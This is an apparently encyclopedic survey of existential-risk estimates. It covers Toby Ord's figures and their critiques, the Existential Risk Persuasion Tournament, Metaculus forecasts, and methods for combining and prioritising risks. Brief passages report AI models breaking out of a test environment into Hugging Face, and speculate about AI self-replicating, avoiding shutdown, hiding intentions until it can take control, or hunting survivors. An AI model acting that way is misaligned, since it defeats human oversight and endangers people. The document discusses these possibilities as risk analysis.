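Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire with no replacement in sight, and the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work to reduce nuclear dangers, after supplying about 45% of the money for it.

Ord saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, much sooner than experts thought possible, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making dangerous biology easier to learn.

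His view of AI was also mixed. He had written the book with game-playing programs in mind, which were built to win and had no information about human values. He found language models more reassuring because they had been trained on a great deal of writing about human values and were not inherently agents (systems that act in the world to achieve goals). Governments had started to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were racing each other. Language models have since become less reassuring because companies now run them as agents, including the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

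Ord has not published a new table. The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a later podcast, still gives his total as roughly one in six. In a July 2026 interview, he told Wiblin (2026) that AI capable of taking over the world had an even chance of being developed by 2038, and that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. In 2020 he had given a similar development a 50% chance within a century. If he now thought it 90% likely within a century and kept his 20% chance that humanity would then lose control, the risk from AI alone would be 18%, more than his old total for all risks. To keep the total at one in six, he would have to think humanity more likely to keep control than he did in 2020.

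### Numbers without data

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on figures like Ord's. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events to count and no theory that predicts one, so their probabilities, the essay argues, are personal feelings expressed as numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research led to modern AI, also says that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he calls a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

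Forecasting smaller disasters is one way to improve on feelings. Harford describes a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years and learn how far to trust the forecasts of larger ones. The systems put the chance of the largest loss at under 5% by 2050. That does not contradict Ord, who was estimating a different outcome over a longer period. A good record of forecasting small accidents might also reveal little about the risk from a superintelligence that behaves well until it can take control.

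*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, from June 2026, makes a more technical objection, that the top-ranked risk is likely to be overestimated because of an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an expert's estimate of each could be up to 100 times too high or too low. The expert will probably overestimate at least one of them many times over, and the most overestimated one will top the list. In the essay's simulations, the top danger's estimated probability is typically more than 50,000 times too high, although the essay says the true factor could be orders of magnitude larger or smaller.

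The size of the effect depends almost entirely on how wrong the estimates are. If Ord's figures are at most three times too high, as his caption suggests, the curse can inflate the top one by no more than a factor of three. The simulation also treats each estimate as a noisy draw, whereas Ord had specific reasons to expect AI to be unusually dangerous. But the objection is a good reason to trust the top figure in any such table less than the others, particularly when it is based on the least data.

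### Does a high risk make prevention more valuable?

Many people who share Ord's concerns think that reducing existential risk is worth far more than almost anything else, because the future could be so long. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts high estimates of the risk for the sake of argument, but argues that a high risk usually weakens this case.

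His simplest model, which extends one by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, the future is worth 999 times as much as a single century. At Ord's 1 in 6, it is worth only five times as much, because humanity would probably die out soon whatever anyone does now.

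Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same existential risk, r. Eliminating this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving the century by r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of later ones. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth r × v/r = v, the value of one century, however high or low the risk is. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of that, which is well worth having but not obviously worth more than ending extreme poverty.

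The result changes if the danger is temporary. Ord believes that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and could reach what he calls existential security, in which risk is low and stays low. If the risk fell from 1 in 6 this century to 1 in 10,000 in each later century, surviving this century would be worth 10,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 167 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall.

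A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that the model makes safety look harder than it is. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would make it almost impossible to survive for ten billion years, which the commenter finds absurd, since engineers routinely make failures much rarer than they once were. Even a small chance of reaching safety makes reducing risk now much more valuable. If there is just a 1 in 100 chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly two centuries, almost 20 times as much as in the simple model. Thorstad's argument does not change the order of Ord's table, but it does mean that a high place in the table is not enough to make a danger the overwhelming priority, because that also depends on whether later centuries will be safer.

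### Whose idea of a good future?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) object to the definition of existential catastrophe used in the table, which is the destruction of humanity's potential. Anyone who estimates the probability of such a catastrophe needs some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field took its idea from a small and unrepresentative group, who tend to value very large future populations and advanced technology. On some versions of the definition, a peaceful and sustainable society that chose never to develop much further would count as an existential catastrophe, even though many people would be glad to live in it.

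They recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from how bad it would be, and giving a much wider range of people a say in which risks are acceptable. They also worry that a small field will produce similar estimates because its members read each other's work. There is some evidence of this in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, which describes moving a long way towards Ord's figures simply because they are his.

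Ord's defenders can answer that his definition leaves open what humanity's potential is, and that he wants people to take a long time to work that out together. The objection is also weaker for extinction, which is bad under nearly every set of values, than for outcomes that people survive. A world in which AI governs well and nobody can vote it out might be a catastrophe to one person and a success to another. They could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the figure should be 1 in 10.

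## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts against superforecasters

Ord's table is one philosopher's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run, asked 169 people to estimate some of the same dangers and argue about them for four months. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had scored unusually well for accuracy on questions about the next year or two. The two groups' estimates were almost as far apart at the end as at the start. Researchers, including the Lancet Commission of October 2026, still rely on these figures.

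### Four stages and a way to pay for accuracy

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran online from June to October 2022. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the tournament's organisers, the economist Ezra Karger. He and Tetlock had noticed how often people cited Ord's figures, and wanted to know whether other experts would give similar ones. They spent about six months on definitions, because earlier forecasts had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

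These definitions exclude some terrible outcomes. The Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity by one estimate, but too slowly to count as a catastrophe. The extinction figures also leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Ord includes in his estimates. Forecasters who agree with him about the facts should therefore still give somewhat lower figures.

Participants first gave their forecasts and reasons in private. Next, they discussed these in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then combined the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

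Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because the outcomes won't be known until then, and nobody could be paid if humanity went extinct. For dates after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast and earned more if they predicted well. This is meant to make participants think carefully, because they have to predict what careful forecasters will conclude. But it also rewards them for knowing a group's opinion when that opinion is wrong. To encourage persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

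### What each group expected by 2100

The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when all are put in order. In the first row, "experts" means all the experts who took part. In the other rows, it means only specialists in that danger: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for disease.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
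|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered disease | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural disease | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. (In Ord's table, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects.) Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of why the order changes. By their figures, about one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54.

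A hostile AI, unlike a nuclear war, could go after survivors in remote places. Some forecasters doubted that it would. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Institute's staff, quotes a team that pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara. Another team argued that an AI could kill such people without meaning to, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

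The experts' column is harder to read as a ranking because different people estimated each risk. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the biology specialists put the probability of extinction from engineered disease at 1%. That is higher than the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear weapons, but nobody knows whether the nuclear specialists would have agreed with the biologists' estimate. The Institute also asked the questions about catastrophic disease in separate surveys, outside the main tournament, in case discussing them gave somebody dangerous ideas. Participants in those surveys did not give reasons for their answers.

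The experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction from nuclear weapons was seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Their medians for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 were close, at 4.5% and 4%, although only four nuclear specialists answered.

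Forecasters also disagreed about how to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe when none had happened. Some used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, a rate that would make a catastrophe likely within decades. Forecasters who put more weight on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis tended to give higher estimates.

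The two groups mostly agreed on questions where they had a long record to work from. Both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%, and they expected similar amounts of global warming.

The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from particular causes, including natural ones, add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction from any cause. Part of the gap may arise because medians do not have to add up, and part may come from dangers not listed separately. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for participants, listed climate as one of four subjects, alongside AI, biosecurity and nuclear war. But the climate questions were about things such as temperature and clean technology, and the organisers did not ask how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe.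 Biodiversity loss was not among the four subjects. The tournament therefore cannot show where climate change or biodiversity loss ranks.

The Institute also asked where more effort should go. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters changed their order only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI was further from getting the amount it deserved.

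### Why four months of argument changed so little

Over the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This cut the gap in percentage points by about half, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because the experts may have been reacting to the news.

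Some arguments were unlikely to persuade anyone. Karger remembers experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one of them often waited more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

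Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes, many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't change their minds because the organisers spread everyone's attention over too many questions.

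The organisers' explanation, given in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is the better evidence, because someone with good reason to expect a danger late in the century would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

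Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both groups may therefore have been more worried than their colleagues who stayed away.

### The sources of the disagreement about AI

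The experts and the superforecasters both expected an advanced AI system this century, with median dates of 2046 and 2060 respectively. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or had changed the world about as much. On that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 6%.

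They disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do to the world. The AI experts estimated a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%, apparently because they expected people to adopt AI gradually and regulate it.

Karger and several colleagues examined the dispute more closely in a follow-up, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*. Some of its 22 participants put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at around 25%, and some at around 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end. They still did not converge, which makes it harder to attribute the tournament's result to its comment threads.

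The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would resolve the disagreement. On average, the most useful one would have closed only about one point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave this only about a 1% chance. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face showed some of these abilities, although escaping from a test is easier than withstanding attempts at shutdown.

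Both sides thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Their estimates of the longer-term danger were also close. The worried group saw a 40% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, or at least halve the population and make life much worse. The sceptics put the chance at 30%, but expected most of the danger to come later. Rodriguez and Harris also discuss the possibility that the sides differ in how fragile they think the world is. The tournament's results support this, since people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease as well.

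Some of the difference may come from how people put numbers on unlikely events rather than from their views on AI. The Institute surveyed members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked again. Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds left on it. They may have meant only "very unlikely" each time. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament, so the effect on both groups is probably smaller, but nobody had tested that when Karger gave the interview.

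### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also forecast AI scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

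The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their AI forecasts alone therefore don't show that they understood technology better.

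Individual participants in both groups were much more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend assumption. These simple assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

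Participants who did well on these questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risk as those who did badly. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. Faster progress affects when powerful AI arrives, but the two groups disagree mostly about what happens afterwards. The superforecasters' answers suggest that even if they became certain that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they would raise their estimate only to about 1%, still well below the experts'. When the Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

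Evidence about longer forecasts is limited. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. This is a modest reason to listen to specialists about slow changes in their own field. It is a weaker reason to accept their views on extinction, because they could study how countries had already acquired nuclear weapons, whereas human extinction has no precedent.

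More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Until there is better evidence, Karger advises anyone making a decision to work through it using each group's figures. If the choice is the same with 0.38% as with 3%, the dispute does not matter for that decision. He also warns that the truth may lie outside the range between the two groups' figures.

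### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Institute has since turned to repeated surveys with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years to track how their opinions change as AI does. In early results from the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The Institute had to correct its presentation of one question, which had asked panellists to predict what others would conclude. Readers could easily mistake such a prediction for the panellists' own view, and reciprocal scoring can cause the same confusion.

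In the fifth round, published in February 2026, the Institute asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did. Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is easy to check against the report.

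A separate panel in 2025 estimated how AI might raise the risk of an epidemic caused by people. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters gave the chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic of this size would be about 3% at the lower estimate and about 14% at the higher. Most such epidemics would be far smaller than the tournament's catastrophes, which would have to kill about 800 million people.

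## Threats that overlap: combining estimates and choosing where to act

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks users of the forecasting website what would cause a global catastrophe if one happened, with a separate question for each cause, such as AI or nuclear war. A catastrophe, much as in the forecasting tournament, means the loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years. If every catastrophe had a single cause, consistent answers would add up to 100%. A reader on an internet forum later noticed that they added up to about 150%. Another tally came to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for engineered disease, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology.

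### Why the answers exceed 100%

Some catastrophes would have two causes. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a government fired its missiles in response, the war could count towards both AI and nuclear weapons. But for such overlap alone to make the answers add up to 150%, half of all possible catastrophes would need two causes each. A related Metaculus question counts only catastrophes "principally due" to AI, and anyone who read the other questions that way would rarely count a disaster twice.

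Humanity could also suffer more than one catastrophe. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the person who created the questions, gives the example of a nuclear war in 2030 followed by an engineered pandemic in 2060. A forecaster who expected both could reasonably give high estimates for both.

Much of the excess probably comes from inconsistency, because different people answer each question and nobody has to make the answers agree. On Metaculus, 468 people had answered the AI question by June 2026. The nuclear question had 272 forecasters a year earlier, and the question about "other risks" has had as few as 30. People who worry about a danger are presumably more likely to answer the question about it.

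Forecasters also have little reason to take care. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on human extinction is to give it the lowest possible probability, since nobody will collect any points if it happens. A commenter on the forum post put the combined chance that a forecaster will be alive in 2100, that Metaculus will still exist and that the forecaster will still care about the score at roughly 1 in 10,000. With odds that low, the score gives forecasters little reason to game the question or to work hard on it.

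Other Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 on one question, while the Ragnarök series implied a 3.66% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. Both could be right, because losing 95% of today's population would still leave about 400 million people alive. But that would mean only about one in twelve disasters on this scale would end in extinction.

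The excess matters most when someone converts the answers into risks. At one point Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 24%. Multiplying that figure by shares that add up to 150% gives separate risks that add up to 36%, which is more than the total they are meant to divide. The ranking of the causes is more reliable, because an error that inflates every answer by the same proportion doesn't change it.

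### From separate risks to a total

The simplest way to combine risks is to assume that they are independent, meaning that one danger striking does not change the chance of another. Humanity survives the century only if it survives every danger, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the risks are r1, r2 and so on, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)...

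The creator of the Ragnarök questions listed Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 for the chance that each cause produces a catastrophe by 2100. AI had 6.16%, about double its figure 15 months earlier, and nuclear war had 2.86%. All the causes together add up to 12.7%, and the formula gives 12.2%. (The post itself gives about 17%, which does not follow from its own table.)

Ord's estimates add up to 19.0%, which the formula reduces to 17.8%. His stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. This difference matters little because Ord meant his figures to show only "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

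If Ord's figure for each danger covers every route from that danger to catastrophe, his total must lie between 10% and 19%, however the dangers are linked. The lower limit is his figure for AI alone, and the total would reach the upper limit only if no two of the dangers ever struck in the same century. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, found that even mild links between dangers changed his own total radically. Links could raise Ord's total a great deal only if his separate figures leave out some routes to catastrophe.

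Ord uses two much larger invented risks, of 90% and 10%, to show the effect of removing one of them. If they are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by only one percentage point, to 90%, because the smaller risk matters only in the one case in ten where the larger one does not strike. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 points, to 10%.

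| How the two dangers relate | Total risk | Saved by removing the 10% risk | Saved by removing the 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| The smaller strikes only when the larger does | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| They never strike together | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

Removing the smaller of two dangers saves nobody if it occurs only in futures where the larger one also occurs. If the two never occur together, removing either one lowers the total risk by the full risk it posed.

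People do not find it natural to multiply chances of survival when deciding which risks to reduce. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) gave 783 Americans an imaginary $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce that likelihood. Because the chances of survival multiply, a small increase in a very low chance can help more than a large increase in a higher one. For example, if the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%.

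The best plan first funds work on the disaster for which the chance of survival, divided by the improvement each dollar buys, is lowest. Once that ratio rises to match the next lowest, the plan splits the money between the two disasters. Participants rightly favoured projects that achieved more per dollar, but they spread the money too evenly. According to a model the researchers fitted to the answers, participants gave the existing chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

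The disasters in the experiment were far more likely than the real ones are in most estimates, with probabilities of up to 99%. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when each risk is below 10%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the first risk is worth only 10% more than an equal cut in the second. None of the risks in Ord's table is above 10%, so comparing projects by how many percentage points each takes off the risk it targets is nearly right.

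### Risk factors

A danger that acts as a risk factor can matter even if it is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly. The size of a risk factor is the current total risk minus what the total would be without that factor.

Suppose existential risk is 15% in a century without a war between great powers and 20% in a century with one. If the chance of such a war is 20%, the possibility of war adds 0.2 × 5 points, or one percentage point, to the total risk. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Ord's own guess.

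If drought and migration caused by climate change raised the chance of that war from 20% to 22%, climate change would add 0.02 × 5 points, or 0.1 points. If its direct existential risk were 0.01%, it would add ten times as much risk through war as it does directly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has guessed at a larger ratio, suggesting that if climate change had about a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction by itself, it might add something like 1 in 10,000 through other dangers.

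The 0.1 points in the example are as attributable to war as to climate change, because preventing either would remove them. A list that gave both dangers full credit would count the same harm twice. Risk factors therefore cannot be added to direct risks to produce a total.

*Compound existential risk* describes a longer chain, in which climate change increases tension between countries and the tension sets off a race to build AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect such a race to make cooperation harder, discourage safety precautions and draw resources away from other dangers. But the effect shrinks with every step. If climate change made serious tension 10 percentage points more likely, tension made a race 10 points more likely, and a race added 10 points to existential risk, the chain would add only 0.1 points. A danger could still matter a good deal if it started many such chains or acted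 on a large risk in a single step.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis. They document some existing effects of AI and argue that these could lead to catastrophe, but do not estimate how large the effects are. Most claims about risk factors have the same weakness. Historians and economists can study whether drought makes wars more common, but nobody has a record of how often wars between nuclear powers lead to existential catastrophe.

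### Compound and systemic catastrophe

In a compound catastrophe, several events combine to cause a disaster that none of them would cause alone. A systemic catastrophe spreads through the connections between things people depend on, so the final loss could be much larger than the first shock. For instance, a failed harvest might lead countries to ban grain exports, which would cause hunger and then revolt in countries that import most of their food.

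Early research mostly studied one hazard at a time. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, whose review *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* covers a literature of more than 3,400 documents, consider Ord's book the clearest example of this approach. Its critics borrowed a method from the study of ordinary disasters, which divides a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In a nuclear winter, the hazard would be the cold caused by soot. Exposure would depend on how many people live off the crops the cold kills, and vulnerability on how much food they have stored. The response would include how quickly farmers switched to hardier crops. Two wars that produced the same amount of soot could therefore kill very different numbers of people.

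The critics' approach of splitting a risk into parts describes better how disasters kill, but it makes their probability harder to estimate, because each part needs its own evidence and the parts affect each other. Ord's single figure for nuclear war might already include a judgement about food stores and trade. The critics' approach states that judgement separately, so other people can examine and dispute it.

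A second disaster could also strike while people are recovering from the first. This happened in Haiti, where a cholera epidemic began nine months after the earthquake of January 2010 and killed about 10,000 people. United Nations peacekeepers had brought the disease into the country. Haiti could get doctors and supplies from abroad, but such help might not exist after a global catastrophe.

Two disasters can overlap without being connected if recovery from the first is slow. For example, if a disaster bad enough to interrupt rebuilding has a 2% chance of striking each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over a five-year recovery and about 64% over a fifty-year one. The length of the recovery is the least certain of these numbers. Late in a long recovery, people might have eaten their reserves, and the specialists who could have helped might be dead.

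Some combinations of threats exist only as scenarios. In one, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a war stops the flights. The particles fall out within a year or two, so warming that the spraying had held back for decades would return quickly, while survivors were trying to grow food. The physics is sound, but nobody yet cools the planet on that scale. There is good evidence for many of the separate steps in a compound catastrophe and for local disasters, but only scenarios for a chain of events that permanently ends civilisation.

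### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates what extra money would achieve by multiplying three quantities, rather than simply recommending the most money for the largest risk. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, which for an existential risk is roughly the size of the risk. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that the next dollar would buy, which is greater when little is already being spent.

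The example below uses two invented threats and an extra $10 million.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk this century | 5% | 1% |
| Current spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that doubled spending would remove | 10% | 10% |
| Increase in spending from the extra $10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that the extra money removes | 0.01% | 1% |
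| Reduction in existential risk | 0.0005 points | 0.01 points |

Threat A is five times as large, but the money does 20 times as much good against threat B. That advantage shrinks as funding for B grows. Once spending on B reaches $2 billion, another $10 million increases it by only 0.5%, and the money does equal good against either threat (ignoring any risk the earlier spending has removed).

At that point the two budgets are in the same ratio as the two risks, five to one. Ord recommends dividing money in proportion to risk when several dangers are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is most tractable. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers of the book wrote for a training programme, objects that he gives no proof of this rule and that its apparent source presents it only as a conjecture. As the example shows, the rule works if doubling any budget removes about the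 same share of the risk it addresses.

The readers' stronger complaint is that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, although the choice of where to act depends on it as much as on probability. They point out that scientists understand disease fairly well, and many of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and policy. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so money spent on that problem may achieve less. If doubling the spending on threat B removed only 0.5% of the risk instead of 10%, B would lose its whole advantage over A. But a poorly understood problem can also have easy discoveries left to make, which is a reason to be unsure about AI's tractability rather than to assume it is low.

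The tournament's superforecasters gave AI the largest share of a small extra sum, although they thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. AI's neglectedness may explain this choice, but their view that AI was more likely to cause extinction would explain it equally well. Hadshar adds that if nothing could be done about the risk from AI, the size of that risk would make no difference to spending.

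Scoring each threat separately can also hide the value of work that helps against several of them. Suppose nuclear winter, a huge volcanic eruption and an engineered crop disease each carry an existential risk of 1%. For the same price, a government could cut any one of these risks by 10%, or build emergency food supplies that cut all three by 6%. The food supplies would rank second for each threat, even though they would remove 0.18 percentage points of risk in total, compared with 0.1 for any of the specialised projects.

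Defenders of scoring can reply that governments choose between actions, so they should score actions rather than threats. A government can estimate the total risk with and without each action, counting its effects on every danger. Elga and colleagues similarly suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. This is the right comparison to aim for, and it works well enough for the food supplies. It works less well for a treaty between great powers, because the treaty's value depends on how much war adds to the risk from AI and engineered disease, and estimates of that are mostly guesses.

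Those guesses leave room for bias. The four readers of Ord's book imagine one person who puts AI first because it is the most probable danger and might give no warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Ord discusses all these considerations but gives no method for weighing them, so a nuclear lobbyist, or anyone else with a favourite cause, could choose the weights that gave the answer they wanted. Publishing the weights would let other people see which ones they disagree with, though it would not settle the dispute.

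The readers propose building resilience first, through secure supplies of food, water, medicine and energy, and then spending on particular dangers. Resilience also helps against dangers nobody has foreseen, which Ord considers much more threatening than nuclear war. It would do little against a superintelligence determined to stop the survivors from recovering.

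## RAND's studies of six hazards, and of AI acting through them

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered a comparison of the threats to civilisation. The act had support from both parties, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency, FEMA. They asked RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, which delivered an assessment of six hazards in October 2024. The following year, a smaller RAND team studied whether AI could use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate to kill everyone.

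### Six hazards and one set of questions

The Act covers the next 30 years. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events bad enough to seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It limits "existential risk" to the chance of human extinction, so a future in which people survive under permanent tyranny would count as a catastrophe at most.

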